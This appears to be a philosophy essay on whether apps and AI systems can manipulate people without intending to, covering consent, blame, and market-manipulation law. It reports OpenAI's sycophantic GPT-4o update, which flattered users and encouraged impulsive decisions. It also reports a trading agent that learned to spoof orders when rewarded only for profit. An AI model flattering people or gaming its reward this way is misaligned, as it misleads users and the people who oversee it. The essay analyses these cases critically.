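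When Ken's statement was accidentally true, fewer than 20 per cent of those who read that version thought he had actually deceived the guest, yet most said that he had lied. They seem to have judged him by what he was trying to do. Roughly three-quarters or more of the participants in every version said that he had intended to deceive, so they did not switch to a sense of "lie" without intent when Ken was a robot. However, Kneer's regression implies that when the statement was true, about 97 per cent attributed this intention to the human and 78 per cent to the robot.

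These results count against the idea that people who accuse a robot of lying have dropped the usual requirements. But they do not show that the participants meant their answers literally. Kneer asked for yes-or-no answers, and people might also say yes if asked whether a car had refused to start, without believing that cars make decisions. In the story, Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so participants who read about the robot had already been told that it had something like a mind. A description of the optimising system would contain only two labels and some counts.

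Stuart and Kneer tested the question more directly by letting participants say that an artificial agent had "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of knowledge proper. Kneer reports that most refused the weaker option. This is some evidence that people attribute knowledge to machines literally, at least in stories that raise a moral issue. Other studies he cites point the other way. Jaime Banks found that people implicitly treat robots as having minds to much the same degree as humans, but are unwilling to say explicitly that robots have minds. Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people would call a machine's painting art but denied that the machine had wanted to make a painting or had made one intentionally.

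The painting study suggests that people can classify a product in the usual way without attributing the usual state of mind to its producer. They might likewise regard text B as a guilt trip but deny that the optimising system was trying to make anyone feel guilty. Only a study of manipulation could show whether they would also call the system manipulative.

Such a study would have to separate literal talk from shorthand as well as from metaphor. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deception: a robot told a lie, concealed a capacity or internal state that it had, or gave signs of one that it lacked. Participants judged concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers also asked whether participants believed that other agents were involved in the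 robot's deception. This question is useful here because someone who says that a robot deceived her may be thinking mainly of the people who built it. Asking only whether the robot deceived anyone would not reveal this.

A better experiment might describe the reminder case without words such as "thinks" or "wants" and let participants choose among three answers: the app literally manipulated its users, it did so only in a manner of speaking, or the company did the manipulating. Participants could then say whether the app itself owes the users an apology. If those who chose "in a manner of speaking" said yes, they would be drawing an inference that loose talk is not supposed to support.

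Kneer argues that philosophers' demanding accounts of intention matter little in practice, because ordinary ideas about minds determine how people judge and deal with robots. He is probably right about how people will react, and findings like his could refute a philosopher who claims that nobody means talk of robots' intentions literally. But they cannot show that robots have intentions, because most of his participants could be mistaken, and they cannot show which concept of manipulation people ought to use. They are relevant to whether loose talk is safe, because if many listeners attribute real intentions to machines, a speaker who calls the reminder app manipulative will have to say that she does not mean it was trying to make anyone feel guilty.

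## Manipulation-like influence as a category of its own

In his chapter for Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Sven Nyholm proposes that technologies can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way. Someone could use this term to criticise the reminder app without suggesting that it was trying to make anyone feel guilty.

This is a bolder claim than loose talk, which only has to be useful. Nyholm's term is supposed to pick out a real kind of influence, so if two people disagree about whether text B belongs to that kind, one of them is wrong. Medicine has a similar term, "influenza-like illness", which doctors who track epidemics define by symptoms such as fever and cough, whatever virus is responsible. That term works because doctors have agreed which symptoms count, and Nyholm's term needs agreed criteria too.

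### Why Nyholm stops short of manipulation

Nyholm takes his account of manipulation from Baron's 2003 paper. On this account, manipulative people try to steer others in overly controlling ways. They may deceive people, pressure them, or play on their emotions, needs and weaknesses of character. Pressure includes wearing down someone's resistance and making it embarrassing to refuse. Nyholm agrees with Baron that people who do these things fail to respect others and that manipulativeness is a vice.

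He then considers several claims about technology. The most permissive is that technologies manipulate people outright. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey take a similar view of deception, on which a robot has deceived people if they end up with false ideas because of it, whether or not it could intend that. The claim at the other extreme is that only people manipulate and technologies are their tools. Nyholm sees some merit in both, but he prefers two claims between them, that technologies can relate to people in manipulation-like ways and that they can be part of human–machine collaborations that manipulate people. He uses "technological manipulation" to mean either or both of these.

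Nyholm stops short of the permissive claim because he thinks manipulativeness takes a more sophisticated kind of agency than any current technology has, since people are responsible for their vices. This is not quite the intent requirement, because having an aim would not be enough. He calls a self-driving car an agent of a sort, because it pursues a goal and runs for a while without direct human control. But the car cannot act on moral reasons or fail to act on them, and nobody can hold it responsible. On this view, a language agent that planned to make users feel guilty would still exert only manipulation-like influence.

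Nyholm explains the term by comparing it with emotions. Perhaps no machine can feel joy, but a social robot can have the facial expressions and behaviour that go with it, so its behaviour is emotion-like. A robot might also do some of the things that manipulators do. One of his examples is a sex robot designed to appear to love its user. The user may come to believe in its affection and feel pressure to act in certain ways, and the robot may exploit the user's needs.

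This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a smile is recognisable even on a robot's face, while the outward part of manipulation is often unremarkable without the aim behind it. Desdemona's handkerchief among Cassio's belongings would merely be mislaid if Iago had not put it there to deceive Othello. It is therefore easier to say which part of joy a robot reproduces than which part of manipulation.

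The idea of a human–machine collaboration covers many commercial cases. Nyholm mentions Netflix's recommender system and the software Uber uses to nudge its drivers. People at these companies design, monitor and update systems that serve the companies' goals. He leaves open whether any of those people must want the manipulative effect. If somebody must, the reminder case is not such a collaboration, and only "manipulation-like" can cover it. Otherwise, the developers and their system manipulate users together even though nobody on the team meant to, and it is hard to see what remains of the intent requirement.

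One of Nyholm's remarks seems to undermine the category. Klenk and Jeff Hancock have argued that technological manipulation does not necessarily threaten autonomy. In reply, Nyholm says he finds it counterintuitive to call anything manipulative or manipulation-like unless it involves "somebody's trying to steer another in an inappropriate way". Taken literally, this might exclude the reminder case, because the developers only wanted people to come back. Nyholm probably means "somebody" to include technologies, since he introduced the category for what technologies do themselves. But the remark shows how hard it is to describe the resemblance to manipulation without referring to a manipulator.

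### Threats to meaning in life

Nyholm is mainly interested in how these influences affect people's lives. He lists several things that help make a life meaningful: autonomy, the active pursuit of a worthwhile purpose, relationships based on mutual care and respect, a part in something good that is larger than oneself, achievement, and an understanding of oneself and the world. He argues that anything that threatens even one of these threatens a person's opportunities to live a meaningful life. He thinks technological manipulation threatens all of them, though he does not claim that it makes a meaningful life impossible.

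Much of this damage can occur without a manipulator. A system that keeps someone watching videos all evening makes her more passive and stops her from doing other things. Filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with, give them a one-sided picture of the world and make it easier to demonise outsiders. Nyholm's most dramatic example is the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. The rioters were part of something larger than themselves, though not something good, and many of them reportedly believed a conspiracy theory that social media algorithms had helped to spread.

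In the reminder case the damage is much smaller. A user goes back to the app because she thinks her friends feel deserted. She has misunderstood her friendships, and she may spend half an hour scrolling when she could have called one of those friends.

Nyholm suggests that in less dramatic cases it may not be clear that anybody has done something seriously blameworthy, but something still seems regrettable. One way to describe it is as a loss of meaning. *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* (Nyholm and Rüther, 2023) later argued more generally that the ethics of AI would benefit from attention to meaningfulness.

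However, none of this shows that manipulation-like influences form a category. A long commute also takes time from friends and worthwhile purposes, and it is nothing like manipulation. Nyholm's list can explain why some manipulation-like influences matter, but it cannot distinguish them from other influences. The link with autonomy is also partly a matter of definition. Nyholm says that if Klenk and Hancock found a case of supposed manipulation that posed no threat to autonomy, "manipulation" would most likely be the wrong word for it. Excluding the harmless cases in this way guarantees that the remaining ones are harmful.

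### Which resemblances count

Any two things are alike in some respect. An alarm clock, for example, is like a manipulator in that it gets people to do something without offering them an argument. Nyholm requires an overlap with "key aspects" of human manipulation, and the tactics he takes from Baron are the obvious candidates. But these tactics, which include pressure, are described as things people do to one another. If no agent is involved, "pressure" has to mean something like making one choice harder than another, and in that sense heavy rain also pressures people to stay at home.

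Distorting the target's reasoning is not enough to make an influence manipulation-like. Text B distorts reasoning just as a human guilt trip would. But a misprinted timetable also gives travellers false beliefs, and a bad night's sleep can make someone much too gloomy about her prospects. Neither is much like manipulation. The streak of mud and the stranger who looks like Daniel's former partner raise the same problem here as they did for Barnhill's definition.

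A test based on reasoning also excludes some influences that seem manipulation-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. Her reasoning is sound, yet the malingerer seems to have manipulated her.

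An optimising system could do something similar. If it could vary how long the app keeps unread messages, it might start deleting them after two days because that brings more people back. A user who hurries back to save her messages makes no mistake, but she has much the same complaint as the psychiatrist.

How an influence works may be a better guide than its effect. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert, and users of the reminder app cannot see that return rates determined which text they received. But users who receive text A cannot see this either.

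Perhaps influence is manipulation-like if it works through something other than reasons. Text B would then qualify because it works through guilt. So would many ordinary ways of presenting information. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die, and a surgeon has to put one figure first. Lullabies and the fast music in a gym would also count.

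On the other hand, an app can mislead people using only reasons. An optimising system might learn to tell users about every friend who joins the app but never about those who leave. Each notice is true and gives the user some reason to return, but together the notices mislead her about how many friends she will find there. A test that detects only influences other than reasons would miss this.

Manipulators also respond to their targets, and software can do that very well. In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Geoff Keeling and Christopher Burr describe an online casino that might offer a gambling addict a free bet whenever her cursor movements suggest that she is about to leave. The casino closely resembles a person who changes tactics when his target wavers. But a spelling app that repeats the words a child gets wrong is just as responsive, and a program that sends text B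 every Friday does not respond to its recipients at all.

How the influence feels is no more reliable. Text B feels like a guilt trip, but a friend's justified reproach or noticing a forgotten birthday on the calendar may feel much the same. Many targets of manipulation feel nothing like this. Othello believes he has found out the truth about his wife, and he does not sense that anyone is using him until Emilia exposes Iago's scheme.

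It might be fairer to compare how people feel once they find out about the influence. But Jongepier and Klenk observe that many people respond with disappointment or anger when another person manipulates them, and with confusion, powerlessness, indifference or fatigue when they are manipulated online. If that is right, a test based on these feelings would exclude many of the technologies that Nyholm wants to describe.

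Nyholm could say that none of these features is decisive, and that an influence is more manipulation-like the more of them it has. Cohen's cluster of features works this way, but Cohen uses it to explain manipulation itself. A defender of a separate category would have to say why a missing intention, unlike any other missing feature, means that text B is not manipulation at all.

### Whether the difference is only verbal

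Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition could give the category a firmer boundary. An influence would be manipulation-like if it makes people's reasoning worse and is present partly because it has that effect, although nobody intends the effect. The misprinted timetable would no longer count, because the misprint is not there because it misleads travellers. The gym's music would not count either, because it does not make anyone reason badly. Text B would still count. The influence on the user who hurries back to save her messages would remain outside the category, but Barnhill's definition also omits similar cases between people, so this problem is not specific to machines.

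Removing the words "although nobody intends this", however, leaves something very close to a definition of manipulation that Pepp and colleagues could accept. They would say that the optimising system manipulates users, while someone who adopted the amended version of Nyholm's proposal would call its influence manipulation-like.

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to have both sides stop using it. Here, both would agree that the system keeps sending text B because it makes people feel guilty, that the guilt is excessive, and that nobody was trying to cause it. They would have no disagreement left about text B.

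They could still disagree about some human actions, such as whether the manager would have acted manipulatively if users had merely laughed at her message. But that disagreement is about manipulation proper and gives no reason for a separate category of machine influence.

Barnhill would rather not spend long on such questions. In her chapter for Jongepier and Klenk, she suggests that when people call an online influence manipulative, philosophers should find out what worries them about it and ask whether that feature is a problem. Keeling and Burr think that standard accounts of manipulation, deception and coercion are unsuitable for software agents, and they ask instead whether an influence damages the conditions for authentic choice. These include having options, being able to assess them rationally, and having a reasonably stable sense of who one is. On either approach, a user would not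 need to settle whether text B was manipulation or only manipulation-like before objecting that it gave her a false impression of her friends and made it harder to decide sensibly how to spend her evening.

If the manager had chosen the message, her complaint would leave out the fact that someone had used her. Being used by someone differs morally from being affected by something, and this difference is the best defence of Nyholm's term. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, helps to explain it. Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits the target's capacity to act for reasons, rather than bypassing it, and does so for his own ends. When the manager sends text B, the plan makes use of a user's concern for her friends. The optimising system exploits the same concern without having a plan that involves it. A user who learns that the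 manager chose the message learns how another person was willing to treat her, which she could never learn from the system's counts.

This difference exists whatever we call it. Pepp and colleagues could accept it and say that there are two sorts of manipulation, one of which involves an additional wrong. The term "manipulation-like" still marks the connection between the two that they want a single concept to capture. The choice of term may therefore depend on whether people are more likely to mistakenly think that text B does less harm because nobody intended it, or that somebody must have intended it because it does harm.

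In commerce, though, the line between being used and being affected is not always sharp. Rain affects people without serving anyone's purpose, but the reminder system brings back users who would have ignored text A, which is the sort of result the company wanted. Those users could reasonably say that the company had used them, even though nobody there had planned to use their guilt. Their readiness to feel guilty still helps to explain why the messages continue, so manipulation-like influence seems to fall between the manager's plan and the rain.

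The language agent is harder to place. If its written plan expresses real aims, the users' guilt has a part in a plan, and a boundary drawn by intent would put the agent with the manager. Nyholm's requirement of moral responsibility would leave it with the optimising system. The idea of being used by someone supports Nyholm if "someone" means a being that could have respected the user and failed to. In that case, the third answer should make manipulation proper depend on responsibility as well as intent. But a three-year-old who cries for a biscuit is probably not responsible for what she does, so her crying would also be only manipulation-like, and many people would say that she is simply manipulating her grandmother.

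## What the distinction does to consent, blame and complaint

A person who says "I was manipulated" usually wants something done about it, such as having an agreement undone or getting somebody to admit to having treated her badly. If she can say only that she was subject to manipulation-like influence, it isn't obvious that she can ask for the same things.

### Consent

Suppose a lapsed user returns to the reminder app and sees a request for access to her address book. An optimising system has tested the wording here too, and the version that most people accepted was "Don't shut your friends out again". She feels guilty and presses "Allow". In the other version, the marketing manager picks the same words because she knows they will make people feel guilty.

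Consent changes what other people are allowed to do. Renzo, in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to get to the airport. By agreeing, the owner waives her right that nobody take her car and removes the borrower's duty to leave it alone. Taking it might still be wrong, for instance if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car. Pressing "Allow" works the same way. The company may read the user's address book if her consent is valid, but otherwise it has no permission, even if its records show that she pressed "Allow".

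Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. To decide whether software can undermine consent in the same way, we need to know why manipulation does.

One explanation is that manipulation spoils the target's reasoning. The user has a false picture of her friends and feels guiltier than she should, so her decision may not be the one she would have made with a clear head. This is true whether the manager or the optimising system chose the words. On this explanation, either both consents are valid or neither is.

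But bad reasoning cannot be enough to invalidate consent, because people often consent for bad reasons. If a man lends out his car because his horoscope told him to be generous, the borrower may still take it. The difference seems to be where the mistake came from. The borrower had nothing to do with the horoscope, whereas the company's own request made the user feel guilty, and the company gained from her guilt. Consent can be invalid even if nobody meant to mislead. If a hospital's leaflet misprints the risk of an operation as one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the hospital cannot rely on the signatures of patients who believed it.

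The other explanation is that manipulation subjects the target to someone else's will. In a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia entry quotes, Renzo calls exploiting the target's capacity to act for reasons "a special form of using someone as a means". He thinks this applies even when the manipulation is for the target's own good. Someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her plans cares about her happiness, but he still imposes an end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether to pursue it.

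Renzo's paper is about why manipulation is wrong, but it suggests a view of consent. Consent is supposed to be a person's own decision about her rights, and it seems less her own if it was a step in another person's plan. The manager had such a plan but the optimising system did not, so on this view, users who saw the system's wording would need another reason to say their consent was invalid.

Philosophers of free will face a similar choice. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) examine views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. They explain that a typical problem for these views is a case in which a natural force replaces the manipulator. Suppose lightning damages a server and the app happens to display the guilt-inducing request instead of a plain one. If only another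 person's will can undermine consent, a user who agrees has validly consented, while one who agreed to the same words from the manager has not. But it is hard to believe the company could fairly keep the first user's address book once it learnt what had happened.

Impaired reasoning and subjection to another's will may each be enough to undermine consent. If so, the manager's users could object on both grounds and the system's users only on the first, but both groups would have sufficient grounds to get their address books deleted.

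In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss challenged the idea that manipulation undermines autonomy, arguing that a manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice. She added that autonomous people would not reject every manipulative influence, since courtship is full of them. If she is right, it is harder to explain why even the manager's wording should invalidate consent. The encyclopedia entry replies that false beliefs and pressure can still make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. The user wanted to be a good friend, and handing her friends' telephone numbers to a company may be a poor way to do it. This reply does not depend on who chose the wording.

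Invalid consent does not always mean somebody is to blame. If a patient's brother frightens her into having an operation, and the surgeon has no way of knowing, the surgeon is not to blame even though her consent was invalid. Similarly, the company might have to delete the address books even if nobody there was at fault.

### Blame when nobody meant it

A user who finds out about the manager's plan can resent her for it. If the optimising system chose the message, it is less clear whom the user could resent. Benn and Lazar think that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their autonomy and by showing them disrespect, because the manipulator places herself above them. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein similarly distinguishes the complaint that manipulation insults people's dignity from the complaint that it displaces their own choices. The complaint about displaced choices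 can apply to software, but the complaint about insult seems to require someone who did the insulting.

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a related problem the "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have known how it would behave and could have controlled it. That works for a machine that follows fixed rules, but a machine that learns may change its rules after it leaves the factory. Its makers and operators may then be unable to predict what it will do, and blaming them would be unfair. The machine is not a suitable object of blame either. Matthias thought we would have to either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

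Klenk accepts that a gap of this kind opens if people can be manipulated without a manipulator. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he replies that just as doubts about whether soldiers are responsible for their actions do not excuse their commanders, doubts about machines do not excuse the people who invent and deploy them. He would also rather ask who has a duty to prevent future manipulation than who is to blame for past manipulation. That question may be more useful to a regulator, but it doesn't help a user who wants an apology for having been manipulated.

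A better reply is that designers are responsible for what they failed to check. The developers of the reminder app could not have predicted text B, but they could have predicted that a system rewarded only for return visits might end up using some kind of emotional pressure. That much foresight is often enough for blame. A hotel that never cleans its water tank, for example, is not excused because it did not know which bacterium would grow there.

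*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes a real case of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. It noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

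The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company has an interest in describing the episode as an accident. The account is more credible because it includes the testers' doubts, which reflect badly on OpenAI. If it is accurate, the model flattered people partly because people had rewarded agreeable answers, though nobody at OpenAI wanted it to. There was hardly any responsibility gap, because OpenAI could have tested for flattery even though it could not have predicted any particular compliment, and its own testers had given it a reason to investigate further.

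Suppose a woman showed ChatGPT a weak business plan that weekend, was told it was brilliant, and resigned from her job. She could reasonably ask OpenAI to apologise for releasing the update despite its testers' doubts. The company could not honestly apologise for trying to flatter her, since by its own account nobody was trying to. An apology for carelessness would not sound odd in the way Baron's imaginary apology for unintended manipulation does, because people often apologise for careless acts.

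The reply about checking does not close the gap completely. If careful developers test for every kind of pressure they can think of and text B still gets through, there may be nobody to blame, but the developers may still owe the users something. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame him, but we would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander did. Similarly, we would expect the careful developers to tell users what happened and put right what they could.

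Even when somebody intended the influence, the insult may be smaller than it seems. Of every thousand people who receive text B, about 60 return who would have ignored text A, so the text has only a small chance of changing what any one recipient does. Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation shows less disrespect when it is less likely to succeed. They reason that when an attempt is unlikely to succeed, a failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one. If a lucky success were as serious as near-certain manipulation, everyone on whom the same attempt failed would have a complaint almost as strong as someone whose manipulation was nearly certain, which they find implausible.

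If they are right, the disrespect that separates the manager's case from the system's shrinks when a company sends cheap messages to huge numbers of people, which is how companies most often use technology. But a low chance of success with each person does not obviously make the manager's attitude any better. Someone who sends the same cruel letter to a thousand strangers, hoping to upset a few of them, hardly shows each of them more respect than someone who sends it to one person he knows it will hurt.

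### The target's complaint

A user can also complain about how she came to do something, without accusing anyone in particular. Klenk tries to explain this complaint in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He holds that a person's behaviour, in which he includes her beliefs and feelings, is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. This definition does not refer to what the influencer is capable of.

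Klenk supports this view with variations on *Othello*. In one, Iago turns out to be a cyborg. That seems to make no difference to what is wrong with Othello's belief that Desdemona has betrayed him. In another, Desdemona really has been unfaithful, so Othello's belief is true, but he could still complain about how he arrived at it. If Iago had been honest and a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, the result would be tragic, but Othello would not be a victim of manipulation. Klenk concludes that it matters whether an injustice lies behind the belief, not who or what Iago is.

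The injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way, because some effects of injustice aren't manipulation. Klenk borrows an example from David Enoch, in which a kidnapper keeps a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She plays it to pass the time and comes to love it. Her unjust captivity led to her love of the piano, but nobody manipulated her into loving it. Klenk suggests that she might have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without any injustice.

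Klenk's cyborg example does not help us decide what to say when there is no scheme. The cyborg resembles Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina*, who pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape, and most people who picture a cyborg Iago will picture him scheming. A better test would be a household system that moves linen around and keeps whatever arrangement makes Othello check the house most often. If it left Desdemona's handkerchief among Cassio's belongings, Othello would be misled just as badly. Many people would say that the system had manipulated him, but others would say that he had just been very unlucky.

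Klenk's definition also seems to include too much. In one of his examples, low underpasses keep some of a city's residents from reaching a public beach. He concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them, since they are entitled to use the beach. But these residents are obstructed, and their reasoning may be sound. Coercion raises a similar problem. If a robber threatens a man with a knife, an injustice explains why the man hands over his wallet, yet this is coercion, not manipulation. Klenk treats the two as different, so he needs to say more about which explanations are of the right kind.

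Games raise the opposite worry, that there can be manipulation without injustice. In a chess match, Iago might make moves that lead Othello to defend the wrong side of the board. Klenk answers that Othello has been fooled but not manipulated, because the rules of chess do not require players to show one another their reasons. That is a fair answer, but it means we have to know what people owe one another before we can say whether anyone has been manipulated.

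The same is true of text B. Klenk suggests that we might be entitled to the truth, in which case a false message about a user's friends violates that entitlement. He also argues that an injustice doesn't need a culprit, and cites Miranda Fricker's work on women who struggled to make sense of sexual harassment because they had no shared words for it. That was an injustice even though no one person was keeping the words from them, but it arose from a history of exclusion. If text B got past developers who took every reasonable care, it is unclear whether its recipients have suffered an injustice or merely bad luck. Klenk has shown that they can have a complaint without proving intent, but they still need an argument about what they were entitled to.

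He also cites as evidence an unpublished experiment with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock. Participants read short descriptions of standard cases of manipulation, including Othello's, and rated whether the target had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. They agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about which of these features made them so. Klenk suggests that they were all responding to an injustice. But Iago means to mislead Othello, and if the other cases also involved such intent, it would explain the participants' agreement equally well.

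### What a narrow or a wide definition costs

If manipulation requires intent, a firm can plead that its product was "only manipulation-like". That plea can be true without excusing the firm. A driver who kills someone through gross carelessness can truthfully say that he is not a murderer, but this doesn't clear him, because we have a separate and serious word for what he did. The term "manipulation-like" lacks that seriousness, and to most people it suggests something that falls just short of being wrong.

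A narrow definition may also give firms a reason to stay ignorant. The developers who never read text B are in a better position than the manager to deny that they manipulated anyone, and they would have lost that advantage by reading it. A firm that cared mainly about its reputation might therefore choose not to read such texts. Defenders of the intent requirement can avoid this result by condemning a failure to check as strongly as manipulation itself, but then users gain little from the distinction.

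A wide definition has drawbacks too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the more kinds of influence we call manipulation, the less plausible it is to presume that manipulation is wrong. Cohen accepts this consequence in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, even in a way that other considerations might outweigh, because none of deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy is present in every case. Even a narrower definition that doesn't require intent, such as Barnhill's, would make "she manipulated me" a weaker accusation.

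Another danger is condescension. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller have described many sales practices as manipulative. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational, and that they showed contempt for the decisions of poorer people. If we identify manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning, we may make the same inference about anyone who spends her evenings on an app we dislike. Telling her that her consent doesn't count would take a decision away from her, supposedly to protect her autonomy.

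Benn and Lazar describe a political version of this problem. They ask us to imagine that some of our fellow citizens might be Cylons, the human-looking robots in *Battlestar Galactica* that a central controller can reprogram at any time. We would find it hard to argue with anyone in good faith, even if there were very few Cylons. Similarly, people who believe that technology is manipulating their opponents may stop listening to them, even if the technology hardly works. Careless accusations of manipulation could therefore do some of the damage that people fear from manipulation itself.

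### Whether the label matters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sophie Gibert argued in a 2023 paper that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If a firm uses text B to lie to a user about her friends, then obtains her address book on the next screen without valid consent, she can complain about the lie and about the loss of her privacy. On Gibert's view, it would not matter whether the firm's influence was manipulation or only manipulation-like, because the firm infringed the same rights either way.

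This works less well when the influence is honest. The father who tells his daughter about his bad heart and her mother's last Christmas may be entirely truthful. If his guilt trip is wrong, Gibert has to find a right that it infringes. A right against guilt trips would do, but she could hardly introduce one just for this case, since according to the entry, the rights she appeals to should be ones we already have reason to believe in. An accurate version of text B, sent to a user whose friends really had asked about her, would raise the same difficulty.

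Barnhill also thinks that we can often do without the label "manipulation". In her chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's volume, she collects accusations of online political manipulation from journalists and researchers, and finds that some accuse Facebook of manipulating voters, while others say that somebody is manipulating public opinion, a campaign or a social network. One of her examples is using fake accounts to make a candidate look popular, which can win the candidate real supporters. The objection is that voters get a false impression of the candidate's support. They would get the same false impression if a ranking system made a small group of real supporters look like a crowd, and that impression would need correcting whether or not anyone had planned it.

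For many practical purposes Barnhill seems to be right, but intent is harder to leave out when a user is deciding whether to keep trusting the people who run the app. She would have good reason to trust developers who made an honest mistake more than a manager who set out to exploit her, even if both promised never to send the message again.

Benn and Lazar think that whether an individual user has been manipulated is largely the wrong question. They doubt that online advertising has much effect on most individuals, but a small effect on each can add up to a large effect on a population, which they call "stochastic manipulation". By choosing text B over text A, the reminder company can bring back an extra 60,000 of every million lapsed users. Benn and Lazar would be less concerned about any one of those users than about a few people being able to influence so many, while nobody outside the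 company can find out how well its methods work. They note that even a fraction of a percentage point can be decisive in politics.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the deeper problem is illegitimate power, which individual consent does little to make legitimate. Each user who presses "Allow" decides only about her own address book, but together the users give the company an influence over society that none of them had the authority to grant, even if every request was perfectly clear. Benn and Lazar admit that they have no easy remedy. If platforms showed people what was good for them instead of what kept them engaged, the same companies would have even more control, and Benn and Lazar like giving that power to governments even less.

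Their argument explains why it matters who controls the optimising system, but it applies to text A as much as to text B, since a company that can reach millions of people with harmless notices has the same power. So it cannot replace the user's complaint about the message she received. Their doubts about the effect on individuals rest mostly on studies of advertising published before 2021. A chatbot that someone talks to every day, and that has learnt from ratings which answers people like, may influence that person far more than an advertisement would.

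## What the distinction does in law

A legislator who bans manipulation has to decide whether an investigator must prove intent, a choice financial regulators faced long before chatbots became a concern. If the ban requires intent, the marketing manager's company may have broken it, while a company that let an optimising system choose text B has not, even though their users received the same words. Without an intent requirement, the ban needs some other limit, or it will cover a good deal of ordinary advertising.

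### Market manipulation

US securities law has traditionally tied manipulation to a guilty state of mind. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that moves a share's price, or makes trading in it look active, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), which concerned a broader provision of the same Act, the Supreme Court said the word "manipulative" connotes intentional or wilful conduct.

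There is a practical reason for this. A pension fund that buys a million shares will usually push up the price, and on a chart its purchases may look exactly like a manipulator's. But the fund wants the shares and would rather the price stayed where it was, so its purpose sets it apart from the manipulator.

Since 2010 US law has also prohibited "spoofing" in futures markets, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large orders to sell. Other traders infer that the price is about to fall and lower their own offers. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the large orders. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the offence depends on whether the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order.

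In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial for spoofing. His software placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second, but there was good evidence of what he intended it to do. Its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36 per cent of his small orders and less than 0.1 per cent of his large ones. Like the marketing manager, Coscia had a plan and used software to carry it out.

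The rule is harder to apply when nobody has a plan. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the computer scientist David Byrd put a trading program into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. It learnt to spoof without being instructed to, because that was the most profitable strategy. Byrd then penalised it for behaviour that a second program classified as spoofing, and it learnt to trade without spoofing, at a somewhat smaller profit. A firm that used the first version would have wanted to make money, just as the developers in the reminder case wanted people to come back, but nobody there would have intended to cancel any particular order. US regulators can also use a wider rule that requires only recklessness, but a firm that had no idea what its software was doing may not have been reckless.

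Yesha Yadav, a law professor, argued in 2016 that algorithmic trading also creates problems for liability standards that don't require intent. Small errors are common in very fast markets, which makes it hard to say how much care a firm should take, and strict liability may punish firms for accidents they could not have prevented.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 nevertheless defines most manipulation by its effects. Under Article 12, a trade or order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an artificial price. The article explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. A trader's purposes still matter, because he has a defence if he proves that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The orders placed by Byrd's first program would probably meet the definition whatever its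 owners intended.

Intent does matter for punishment. A companion directive requires most EU countries to make serious market manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional. European law therefore has one broad concept of market manipulation and reserves the harshest penalties for people who meant to do it.

This works partly because financial regulators have a fairly definite idea of what goes wrong. A sell order that the trader intends to cancel gives a false impression of how much people want to sell. It is harder to say when a message has made someone feel too guilty, because guilt has no benchmark comparable to a market price.

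### The AI Act's ban

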